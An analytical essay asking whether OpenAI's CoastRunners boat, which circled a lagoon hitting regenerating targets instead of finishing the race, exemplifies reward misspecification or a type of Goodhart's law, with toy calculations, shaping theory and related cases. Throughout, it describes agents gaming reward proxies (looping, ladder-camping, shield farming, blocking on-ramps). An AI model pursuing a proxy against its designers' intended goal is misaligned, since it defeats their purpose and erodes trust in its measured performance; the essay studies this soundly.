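# Is the CoastRunners boat a case of Goodhart's law, and if so, of which type?

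## What the boat did and what OpenAI reported in 2016

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Instead of finishing the race, the boat learned to collect points by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the behaviour in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (21 December 2016). Writers on AI safety still cite the case but classify it differently. Some call it a badly specified reward, others call it an instance of Goodhart's law, and one published classification assigns it to a particular type of that law. The right classification depends partly on what OpenAI measured, and OpenAI published rather little.

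OpenAI trained the boat by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns through trial and error which actions to take. After each step, a reward function gives the agent a number, which in CoastRunners came only from the points in the game's own score. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward over a run, r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T, where r_t is the reward after step t and T is the number of steps.

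The true goal of the people training the boat was for it to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. Training on the proxy led to the circling in the lagoon (the "lagoon loop" from here on).

### Goodhart's law and the other candidates

Goodhart's law takes its name from Charles Goodhart, an economist who remarked in 1975 that a pattern people have observed in statistics is liable to break down once they lean on it to control something. Exam results are the familiar illustration: they track what pupils know fairly well until schools begin teaching to the exam. Manheim and Garrabrant later split the law into four mechanisms, and two papers that summarize their scheme, *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), give the gist of each:

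- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise, as when a basketball team drafts on height alone.
- Extremal Goodhart: hard optimization pushes into a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so raising the proxy directly may leave the goal where it was.
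- Adversarial Goodhart: another party, with a different goal, games the proxy.

The case may also be explained without any of the four types. Reward misspecification means only that the best policy under the reward function is not the policy its designers wanted. Specification gaming is the resulting behaviour, which satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. Neither term requires that score and winning were ever correlated.

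### The post of 21 December 2016

OpenAI had recently begun experiments on Universe, its software for training and measuring agents on games and other programs, and CoastRunners was one of the games. Clark and Amodei write that most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

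That word matters more than any other in the post for the question of Goodhart's law, because Goodhart was talking about observed regularities, while Clark and Amodei describe an assumption. They do not mention anyone checking it beforehand. Both training and evaluation relied on the assumption, since the score was the reward in training and the measure of performance in the benchmark. By that measure, an agent circling in a lagoon beats a human racer, and only somebody watching the boat would notice the problem.

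The boat turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and knocked over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. This timing suggests that the boat had not simply got stuck. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Any points it lost through the fires and collisions (the post has no figure) were evidently too few to outweigh those it gained from the loop.

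Clark and Amodei claim that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and that the loop earned a higher score than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. The second claim is much stronger, because it compares the agent with the best possible finishing run rather than with what some people scored. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human players averaged 1,000 points and the agent 1,200. If a perfect finishing run were worth 1,100, the loop would beat every finisher. If it were worth 1,500, the agent would only have outscored people who missed a lot of targets, and the second claim would be false.

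OpenAI also gave less support for its claim that the boat scored higher than any normal run could. It didn't state the maximum score for a normal run or explain how anyone had calculated it. Someone may have added up the targets on the route, or may have used the best finishing score on record, which would be weaker evidence. The claim is plausible, since a race ends and the lagoon targets keep reappearing. But the charge of misspecification depends on this claim, and the better-known 20 percent figure cannot support that charge instead.

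A boat that scores at a steady rate by looping will, given enough time, beat any fixed finishing score by any margin. The agent's average lead over human players was only 20 percent, so something ended the runs. It could have been the game's clock, the other boats finishing, or a limit that OpenAI set. At a steady scoring rate, and ignoring any points the boat picked up on its way to the lagoon, a sixth less looping would have brought the agent down to the human average. The size of the lead therefore depends on a stopping rule that OpenAI didn't describe in the post.

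In their post, Clark and Amodei describe the problem as a "misspecified reward function". They explain that capturing exactly what one wants from an agent is hard, so researchers tend to fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". The post does not mention Goodhart, but its description of proxies is close enough to Goodhart's law that one can see why others made the connection.

Their suggested remedies point the same way as their vocabulary. Besides more care in designing rewards, they list three lines of research:

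- learning from demonstrations, so that the agent imitates people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course;
- human feedback on the agent's behaviour, of which a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling;
- transfer learning, where training on many similar games would let a system infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing.

All three change where the agent's objective comes from. None involves optimizing the score less hard, the remedy one would expect from someone who thought the boat had pushed a sound proxy too far. The post comes closest to that idea when it warns that the third remedy, a reward function built with neural networks, could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. But that warning is about a possible future remedy, whereas the score in CoastRunners was created by the game's makers.

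### The rules of the game

Three rules of the game would help settle how to label the case: whether finishing earns points, whether there is a time limit, and whether hitting a target does anything for the boat besides raising the score. The 2016 post doesn't state any of them explicitly. It rules out a direct reward for progress, but not necessarily a bonus for finishing. If the second numerical claim is right, any such bonus was too small for normal play to match the boat's score.

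There is little evidence about the game from outside OpenAI. According to *Coast Runners*, an instructions page on the games portal JoriGames, the game has nine circuits and the aim is to reach the finish line ahead of the other racers. This matches OpenAI's interpretation of the true goal. The page doesn't mention points, targets, a finishing bonus or a clock.

Amodei gave more details the following summer in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said that the race lasts a few laps, that passing targets is the only way to get points, and that the targets "also give you turbo", which makes the boat go faster and faster. If he was right, there was no bonus for finishing. The turbo matters for the causal label because a boat that hit targets while staying on the course would gain speed as well as points, so a high score would be partly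 a means to winning.

Amodei worked on the experiment, and nothing in the interview contradicts the post. But he was speaking months afterwards, and memories of this case do shift. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled a single "high-score barrel", while the post describes three targets. Amodei's remarks about turbo and points deserve some trust, but less than the post.

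The time limit is unknown because neither the post, Amodei, nor the portal gives one, and no official rules page for the game seems to be available.

### How Universe read the score

The agent had no access to the game's internal workings. Universe showed it the pixels on the screen and accepted keystrokes and mouse movements in return, the same interface a person has. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), published at the launch on 5 December, explained that researchers working with old Atari games could read a player's success from the program's memory, but that web games written in Flash store it in too many different ways. Many of these games display a score, so OpenAI built a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to read the number off the screen. The software then passed that number to the agent as reward. Ready-made text recognition had struggled with the games' odd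 fonts, moving backgrounds and flashy animations.

At launch, a thousand Flash games were available, and a hundred of them had reward functions. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had worked on several racing games after some standard tricks such as reward normalization (rescaling the rewards to a convenient range). According to the documentation published with the code, the games ran in real time and did not pause while the agent chose its next action. Hitting three targets just as they reappeared was a fair achievement under those conditions.

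CoastRunners presumably got its reward this way too, though neither of the December posts confirms it. If so, the reward could have diverged from the true goal because the network misread the score or because the score failed to reflect the race. When OpenAI introduced Universe's successor, Gym Retro, it conceded that Universe environments were "often unreliable due to screen-based detection of game state". But misreading does not seem to explain the boat's behavior. Clark and Amodei attribute it to the layout of the targets, and a boat that knocks over three targets every time they reappear would accumulate points even if the network read the score perfectly.

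### What OpenAI did not report

The 2016 post is a few hundred words long and is the only written account from the time of the experiment that has any figures in it. The entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, AI Incident Database's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, classes the problem as one of "specification" on the strength of that post alone and adds no data. Several things that a research paper would normally contain are missing:

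- The learning algorithm. The starter agent that OpenAI released for Universe uses A3C, a standard method in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel, but nothing ties the boat to it.
- How training began. Clark, in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, explained that OpenAI seeded Universe agents with examples of good human play before reinforcement learning took over. Whether the boat had such a start is unknown.
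- The learning curve. The agent may have learned to race and then left the course once the lagoon paid better, or it may have found the lagoon before it ever finished a lap. An argument that optimization drove the boat out of familiar territory would need the first story.
- The number of training runs, and how many of them ended in the loop. The post speaks only of "our agent".
- The human players: how many there were, how practised, how widely their scores varied, and whether they were playing for points or for first place.
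- The raw scores, the length of a run, and which circuit the boat was on.

Clark and Amodei report no measured relation between score and finishing, either for people or for earlier versions of the agent, and this is the omission that matters most for Goodhart's law. OpenAI had scores from human players and could have compared each one with that player's finishing time or place. If high scorers also tended to win, the lagoon loop broke a real regularity; otherwise there was no regularity to break, and the score was already a poor measure of racing before the agent played.

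## Reward misspecification: the explanation that needs no Goodhart label

To check whether the best policy under a reward function is the one its designers wanted, one needs to know the reward function, the rules of the game and what the designers intended, but not how earlier players performed.

If the agent optimizes well, misspecification is enough to predict trouble. If the best policy outscores the best normal racing policy by some margin m, then any agent that scores less than m below the maximum is not racing normally. OpenAI stated that the loop scored higher than any normal run could, which is the premise this argument needs. The argument explains why a competent agent would give up the race, but predicting a loop in this particular lagoon would also require knowing where the targets are and how fast they reappear. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned the race into a small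 test environment, also describes the original as a "reward misspecification problem".

Watching the boat circle would not have been enough to show this. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) produced the same bad behaviour from two different causes, using a five-by-five grid built for teaching. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the far corner and loses 0.1 for each step. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10 points, but Jueng changed this penalty to a reward. When the reward was 5 points, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs, which looks like a plain case of a bad reward.

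Yet when Jueng computed the best policy exactly, it still went to the far corner, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. Both are below face value because later rewards count for a little less. The pit was closer and ended the run, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn that the corner gave a higher return. With 20 points for a pit, entering it was the best policy, and the agent again did so in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the corner to the pit when a pit is worth 7.774 points. Jueng reports having at first mistaken the 5-point case for reward hacking.

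The boat could have had the same problem, since an agent that found the lagoon early and never learned to finish would look the same on screen. If OpenAI's comparison with normal runs is correct, it rules this out, because the agent could not have scored higher by practicing racing more. This holds even if the loop is not the highest-scoring policy, which OpenAI did not compute, as long as the loop outscores every normal finish.

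*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent, since a well-trained agent does what the reward function rewards. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the second term but also attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that when the aim is only to test algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a benchmark for testing algorithms, so by that standard the boat did well.

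### A toy course

All the numbers here are invented. A run lasts 100 seconds, which is how long a good boat takes to finish the course. It hits 20 targets worth one point each along the way, and finishing adds no points. In the lagoon, three evenly spaced targets each reappear 12.5 seconds after being hit, and the boat takes the same time to complete a circuit. If we ignore the trip to the lagoon, the boat completes eight circuits and scores 24 points, 20 percent more than it would by racing. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this is a lead over the best finishing run. A boat that splits its time between the course and the lagoon, without finishing, scores somewhere in between.

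More generally, if the targets take d seconds to reappear and finishing earns a bonus of b points, looping earns 300/d points and racing earns 20 + b. Without a bonus, racing scores higher when d is above 15 seconds. If d is 12.5 seconds, racing scores higher when b is above 4 points. At exactly those values, the two tie and the agent could learn either.

| Toy course | Racing at once | Looping throughout | Best policy |
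|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 24 | Loop |
| Targets reappear after 16 seconds | 20 | 18 | Race |
| Finishing bonus of 5 points | 25 | 24 | Race |
| Run lasts up to 200 seconds | 20 | 48 | Loop |
| Up to 200 seconds, bonus of 5 points | 25 | 48 | Loop for 100 seconds, then race (49) |

The 5-point bonus in the last row is a partial fix. It gets the boat over the line, but only after the boat has spent half the run in the lagoon, and the true goal was to finish quickly. For racing immediately to be the best policy in a 200-second run, the bonus would have to exceed 28 points. It would also have to shrink by more than 0.24 points per second of delay, the rate at which the boat scores in the lagoon. OpenAI published neither the reappearance time nor the length of a run, so we can't put the real values into the formula.

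The agent's skill also matters. A clumsy boat that needed 16 seconds for each circuit would collect 18 points in the lagoon and do better by racing, if it could race well. Once its circuits took less than 15 seconds, looping would score higher. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so an error in the reward can stay hidden until agents improve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents of different capacity on nine misspecified rewards and checked whether behaviour shifted abruptly as capacity grew.

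They also distinguish three ways in which a reward can be wrong:

- Misweighting: the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- Scope: the reward measures the right things over too narrow a domain.
- Ontological: the reward uses different things to capture the same concept.

CoastRunners fits the ontological description best, since hitting targets stood in for progress around the course. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* uses "misspecified" more loosely than the definition above. One of its nine rewards gave too little weight to movement, yet training on it did not lower the true reward.

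### Paying for progress

Points for targets seem like a sensible way to guide a boat along its course. Researchers call this reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent along the way so that it can start learning before it reaches the finish. The practice had gone wrong in much the same way eighteen years before the CoastRunners boat. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

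The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every step loses one point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step forward between positions also earns 3 points, a step forward gains 2 in total and a step back still loses 1. Each trip there and back then gains one point, so an agent can always score more by delaying the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes this, because a trip there and back then loses 2 points, as it did without the extra reward.

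Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this cure. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s of the game. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it, whatever potential the designer picks.

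The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the most that an agent can expect to earn after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged (E) over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

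This has the same form as the previous equation, with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So Q − Φ gives the value of each action with the extra reward added. In a given state, Φ(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it can't change which action has the highest value.

Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so after T steps the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). This depends only on where the run began, where it stopped and how long it took. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where only the start and end of a path matter. With γ = 1, the sum over a closed loop is zero. With γ below 1, a single loop need not sum to zero, but over an endless run the discounted sum is −Φ(s_0) by any route, as long as the potential is bounded.

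After one circuit of the lagoon, the CoastRunners boat is back in the same place, with the same three targets about to reappear, but it has gained three targets' worth of points. No potential that depends only on the boat's position and the state of the targets could produce that gain. The running score rises with each circuit, but it cannot serve as the potential either, because when γ = 1 the theorem requires the potential to have the same fixed value at the end of every run, and the final score differs from run to run.

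Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat's behavior by saying that its shaping reward was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. The points were indeed not potential-based, but calling them a shaping reward is slightly inaccurate. Shaping adds to an underlying reward, and by Amodei's later account the targets were the only source of points, so there was no reward for finishing whose best policy the points could have changed. The theorem is more useful for showing what OpenAI might have done instead. On the toy course, suppose Φ rises steadily from 0 at the start to 20 at the finish, and the boat is rewarded for changes in Φ. With γ = 1, finishing still earns 20 points and a circuit of the lagoon earns nothing. Adding a penalty for each second would favor finishing quickly.

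Checkpoints can work too, as long as the agent can't earn the reward for any of them twice. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent on a grid must pick up numbered flags in order before heading for the goal. The potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected. Returning to an old flag doesn't change that number, so the agent earns no extra reward for it.

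Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. On the toy course with a 16-second wait, for example, the target points are still not potential-based, but racing remains the best policy.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that even a small reward for an intermediate step can do large damage. The agent waits in a starting state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses one point, collects M points at the goal, and returns to the starting state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages just under one point per step because the waits are so long. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for the intermediate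 state, continuing to the goal averages about 1.03 points per step under that reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and loses a point at every step under the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to a goal that the agent can't revisit often and an intermediate state that it can. The boat race has both, since the boat finishes once and the lagoon targets keep reappearing. Their paper cites the boat and the bicycle as earlier cases. It describes the bicycle as circling its goal, but in the passage that Klassen quotes from the 1998 paper, the bicycle circles the starting point.

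Rewards learned from people can have the same flaw. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents learned to play Atari games from a reward model trained on human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model rewarded the agent for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy for the boat's behaviour, but a reward model trained on such feedback can also reward the means to a goal.

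### Whether the reward or the lagoon is at fault

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to judging the reward function by itself. They think the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been somewhere else or the track had no lagoon. The toy course supports their objection by showing that the reward function alone doesn't determine which policy scores higher. Lengthening the wait from 12.5 to 16 seconds turns looping from the best policy into the worse one, though each target still earns one point.

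Their example from the strategy game StarCraft II is similar. Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again instead of finishing the enemy off. With the same reward, they would have had no such cycle to exploit against units without these shields. The designers could have stopped the shields from growing back or subtracted the regrown points from the reward. Subtracting them would have made the reward track changes in the enemy's total strength, and with γ = 1 a full cycle would have given no net reward.

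Krakovna and colleagues had an answer to this objection in 2020, when they counted the choice of training environment, together with the reward, as part of the task specification. Dharna and colleagues accept this too, and write that rewards and the constraints of the environment jointly specify a task. The answer seems right, because a reward function has a best policy only in a particular environment. The objection is fair against the phrase "faulty reward function" in the title of OpenAI's post, if the phrase means that the fault was visible in the scoring rule. It does not refute the charge that the score favoured the wrong policy on that course.

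Under the wider definition, which includes the environment in the specification, almost any unwanted behaviour by a well-trained agent counts as misspecification. The main alternative is poor training, as with Jueng's 5-point pit. The label is therefore little help in deciding what to repair. For CoastRunners, it helps to separate the game makers' decisions from OpenAI's. The makers had already placed the targets and set them to reappear, and OpenAI chose to use the resulting score as the reward for an agent that was supposed to race.

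Designers who write their own rewards usually get a chance to notice such loops. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports no blatant cases in research on self-driving cars, and suggests this is because researchers tune their rewards by trial and error and would remove a loop once they saw it. OpenAI used the game's existing reward unchanged, and published the loop it found.

### Why the score looked like a good proxy

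Misspecification explains why a capable agent would abandon the race, but not why OpenAI's researchers expected the score to work. They had some reason to, since the targets lay along the route and a person trying to finish would hit many of them in passing. It was therefore natural to take a high score as a sign of good racing. In other games, researchers use the score because they have little choice. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained on the score of NetHack, a dungeon game that players win so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. People needed a substitute for winning in NetHack, which explains why they used the score but doesn't show whether high scores had ever gone with winning.

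Suppose two groups of people play the toy course. In the first group, faster players also hit more targets, so the score is a good guide to who wins. In the second, fast players cut corners and miss targets, so the winner usually has a low score. The reward is equally misspecified in both cases, because racing earns at most 20 points and the loop earns 24 whichever group is playing. With the second group, researchers who checked past results would have seen that the score was a poor guide. With the first, they would have had reason to trust the score, and it would have stopped being a good guide only once an agent trained on it. Goodhart's law describes that kind of breakdown, which the definition of misspecification does not cover.

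## What a case must show to count as Goodhart's law

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes what led him to this. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could have weakened any economic pattern, but Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had picked as targets. He meant the law as a throwaway line, and based it on a limited set of observations rather than a theory.

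Most people know the law from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that this wording leaves out a good deal. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, yet temperature remains a good measure. The banks got into trouble because they targeted money in the hope of controlling something else. Davies adds that people game targets in many ways, and that Goodhart's law covers only one of the ways targets go wrong.

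The definition that writers on AI use most comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They speak of a Goodhart effect when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They also admit that the term has spread so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and that their four types do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Still, the 1975 wording and their definition agree on what has to happen:

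- the proxy and the goal went together over some set of cases;
- somebody then pushed on the proxy in order to get more of the goal;
- the relationship broke down because of that push.

Strathern's slogan needs the same history, since a measure can only cease to be good if it was good before.

One traffic simulation meets all three conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a few self-driving cars to shorten everybody's commute, and used average speed as the proxy. They first ran a common model of human driving and confirmed that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Then they trained the cars on speed alone. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, negative total commute time, fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380. OpenAI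 also optimized a proxy in CoastRunners, and the result was just as far from the goal, but it published no comparable check that the proxy tracked the goal before optimization.

### The argument against any Goodhart label

Nobody seems to have published a case against calling the boat an instance of Goodhart's law, but one is easy to build from the 2016 post:

1. Goodhart's law concerns a relationship that someone has observed.
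2. OpenAI assumed that score went with finishing and never measured it.
3. The lagoon loop was worth more than any normal finish from the start, before any agent had trained on the score.
4. So there was no relationship to collapse, and the reward was simply wrong all along.

The word "observed" in the first premise appears in the 1975 wording and in Garrabrant's forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which introduced the four types and describes the proxy as "observed to correlate" with the goal. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) also starts from past data. In its model, a statistician fits a formula to honest records, publishes it, and applies it to new people, who can alter their own records at a cost. Suppose the formula adds 2 to a person's predicted outcome for each unit of some quantity, and inflating that quantity by a units costs the person 2a². The person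 gains 2a from the higher prediction, so the best choice is to inflate by half a unit, which makes the prediction 1 too high. The formula was accurate for the old records and went wrong only because people responded to it.

But it is hard to see why a case should count as Goodhart's law only if someone had observed the pattern. If no one had kept statistics on money and income, the same policies would presumably have broken the same pattern, though the banks would have had less reason to choose them. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires only that the relationship existed. For CoastRunners, this weaker requirement still means that score and finishing the race must actually have gone together somewhere.

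The second premise fits OpenAI's post, but the assumed relationship may still have existed, and there was some reason to assume it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people who write a reward by hand usually imagine a range of behaviour and choose a reward that captures the goal within that range. They accordingly define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some "base policy", such as ordinary human driving. For CoastRunners the obvious base policy is human racing, since Clark and Amodei expected nearly everyone to try to finish. The missing measurement leaves a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that there was no correlation.

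The third premise is probably true, given OpenAI's claim about normal runs, but it proves much less than it appears to. Teaching to the exam was always a good way to raise marks, even when hardly any school did it and marks tracked knowledge well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows for this when it describes a misspecified proxy as one that correlates with the true objective "across some distribution of policies" without being robustly aligned with it. A proxy can correlate well with the true objective even if the policy that scores best on the proxy is bad, as long as few people use that policy.

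The premise would also rule out too many cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which opens with the CoastRunners boat, calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. When the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, almost no proxy meets this condition except trivial ones and those equivalent to the true reward. So a policy that does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward is nearly always available from the start. If its availability meant that nothing could collapse, almost no case in reinforcement learning would count as Goodhart's law, and the traffic simulation wouldn't either.

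The remaining question is whether there was a set of runs, before training or apart from it, in which boats with high scores tended to finish the race.

### Which runs to count

A correlation needs a set of cases and a weight for each. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes this explicit by putting a probability distribution over the available options before defining any correlation between measure and goal. For CoastRunners, the options are runs of the game, and the reference population is the set of runs used to judge the relation between score and finishing the race.

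The main reply to the argument above is that OpenAI's researchers had human players in mind, and that human players with higher scores plausibly were more likely to finish. Ten invented runs on the toy course, each lasting 100 seconds as before, show how much the argument depends on which players are counted.

| Run | What the boat does | Score | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Races and hits every target | 20 | Yes |
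| B | Races and misses two targets | 18 | Yes |
| C | Races and misses four targets | 16 | Yes |
| D | Races slowly and runs out of time | 14 | No |
| E | Races more slowly still | 12 | No |
| F | Crashes halfway round | 10 | No |
| G | Races for 75 seconds, then loops | 21 | No |
| H | Races for 50 seconds, then loops | 22 | No |
| I | Races for 25 seconds, then loops | 23 | No |
| J | Loops throughout | 24 | No |

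Runs A to F are typical of how people play. If a finish counts as 1 and a failure to finish as 0, the correlation between score and finishing is 0.88. The average score is 15, and half the boats finish, so the average for finishing is 0.5. For each run, we multiply the score's difference from 15 by the finish's difference from 0.5, and these products add up to 9. The squared differences add up to 70 for the scores and 1.5 for the finishes, which makes the correlation 9/√(70 × 1.5), or 0.88. Anyone who had seen only these six runs would have had good reason to trust the score.

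With the four looping runs included, boats that finish and boats that don't both average 18 points, so the correlation between finishing and score is exactly zero. The next table adds other ways of choosing the runs.

| Runs counted | Correlation of score with finishing |
|---|---|
| A to F | 0.88 |
| A to J | 0 |
| A to J, plus 90 boats steered at random that score 1 point each and never finish | 0.51 |
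| The five highest scores among A to J | −0.71 |
| Six different people: three cut corners and finish with 10, 11 and 12 points; three hit every target they reach but run out of time with 13, 14 and 15 | −0.88 |

The set of all possible steering can't settle the matter without an appeal to human habits, because it has no natural weights. If every sequence of key presses counts equally, nearly all boats wander about, score next to nothing and never finish. The few competent boats stand out on both measures, so the correlation recovers to 0.51 even with the loops still in the sample. The ten-run sample, in which four runs are loops, is weighted just as arbitrarily. Loops are rare in random steering and absent from ordinary racing, and become common only when somebody trains a boat on the score.

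The last row describes players for whom the score was never a good measure. The argument against the Goodhart label succeeds for that group, because a looping agent would be exploiting a measure that was already bad rather than spoiling a good one.

We can only guess which group the real players resembled. The targets lay along the route, and if Amodei was right about the turbo, a player who skipped them would have been slower and scored fewer points. That makes a positive relationship more likely than a negative one. OpenAI's human players might all have finished, in which case a correlation with finishing would be undefined because finishing did not vary, and we would need their times or places instead.

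Even a sample in which everybody finished would contain a simpler regularity, which is that high-scoring runs finish. In the toy sample, all three people who scored at least 16 finished. Across all ten runs, seven boats scored at least 16, and only three of them finished.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues correlate the rewards of single steps rather than whole runs, so whether the score counts as a proxy depends on how one divides the goal into steps, as well as on who is steering. Run A can be split into 100 one-second steps of equal weight, with a true reward of 1 for the step in which the boat crosses the line and 0 for the rest. Twenty steps contain a target. If the last step is not among them, the correlation is about −0.05, so the score would not count as a proxy under their definition, even though the boat raced perfectly. If the twentieth target is on the finish line,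 the correlation is about 0.20. Rewarding progress in every second would be more sensible, since a boat that has stalled makes no progress and hits no targets.

### Whether the relationship broke or failed to carry over

A stricter critic could accept the 0.88 and still deny that the pattern collapsed. The agent doesn't affect the human players, so if OpenAI tested them again, the high scorers would presumably still finish. In Goodhart's example, the pattern broke in the same economies that had shown it, whereas the CoastRunners agent was a new kind of player for whom the pattern may never have held.

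The critic has a point under a narrow reading of the 1975 sentence, but Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme doesn't require the old pattern to change, because one of their types covers optimization that moves into a region where the old relationship doesn't apply. The critic's demand would be met if the agent's early runs had shown the correlation and its later runs had lost it. It could also have been met if OpenAI started the boat, like other Universe agents, from examples of human play, because the agent's early policy would then have overlapped with human racing.

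*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* made this comparison within a single training run. It measured the correlation between proxy and true reward at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained agent) and again after training, using 30 runs for each. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but still high, even though they had learned to raise the proxy at the expense of the goal. Only one of the four environments had a negative correlation, a traffic task whose reward is of the ontological kind, which is also the kind that best fits CoastRunners.

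Those results count against treating a loss of the true goal as proof of a collapsed correlation. Proxy and goal can still be correlated across a trained agent's runs even when the agent does worse on the goal than before. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the reverse, a benign case in which the proxy stops correlating with the goal but the goal keeps rising as optimization continues. So we can tell from the boat's failure to finish that the outcome was bad, but not whether the correlation collapsed.

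### Writers who separate the two ideas, and writers who don't

Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to making the distinction that the argument against the Goodhart label depends on. They consider a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimizing it lowers the true reward, but they would not call this reward hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy. They are defining reward hacking and mention Goodhart's law only as background, but the same reasoning applies to Goodhart's law and would exclude the corner-cutters' version of CoastRunners.

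Most writers in the field closely link Goodhart's law to misspecification. *Embedded Agency* calls the law the "misspecification-amplifying effect" because optimization turns a slight difference between what we ask for and what we want into a large one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives this a mathematical form for language models. It splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and works out how training shifts the model towards answers with a high combined score. In one small example, the reward looks predictive on the training data, but training the model on that reward lowers the share of acceptable answers.

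On this account, misspecification is the flaw and Goodhart's law describes how optimization magnifies it. This distinction is useful and fits the boat quite well, since an unskilled agent would have done little damage with the same reward. But amplification alone is too weak a test for Goodhart's law. Training also amplifies the flaw in a reversed reward, which was never a good measure in the first place.

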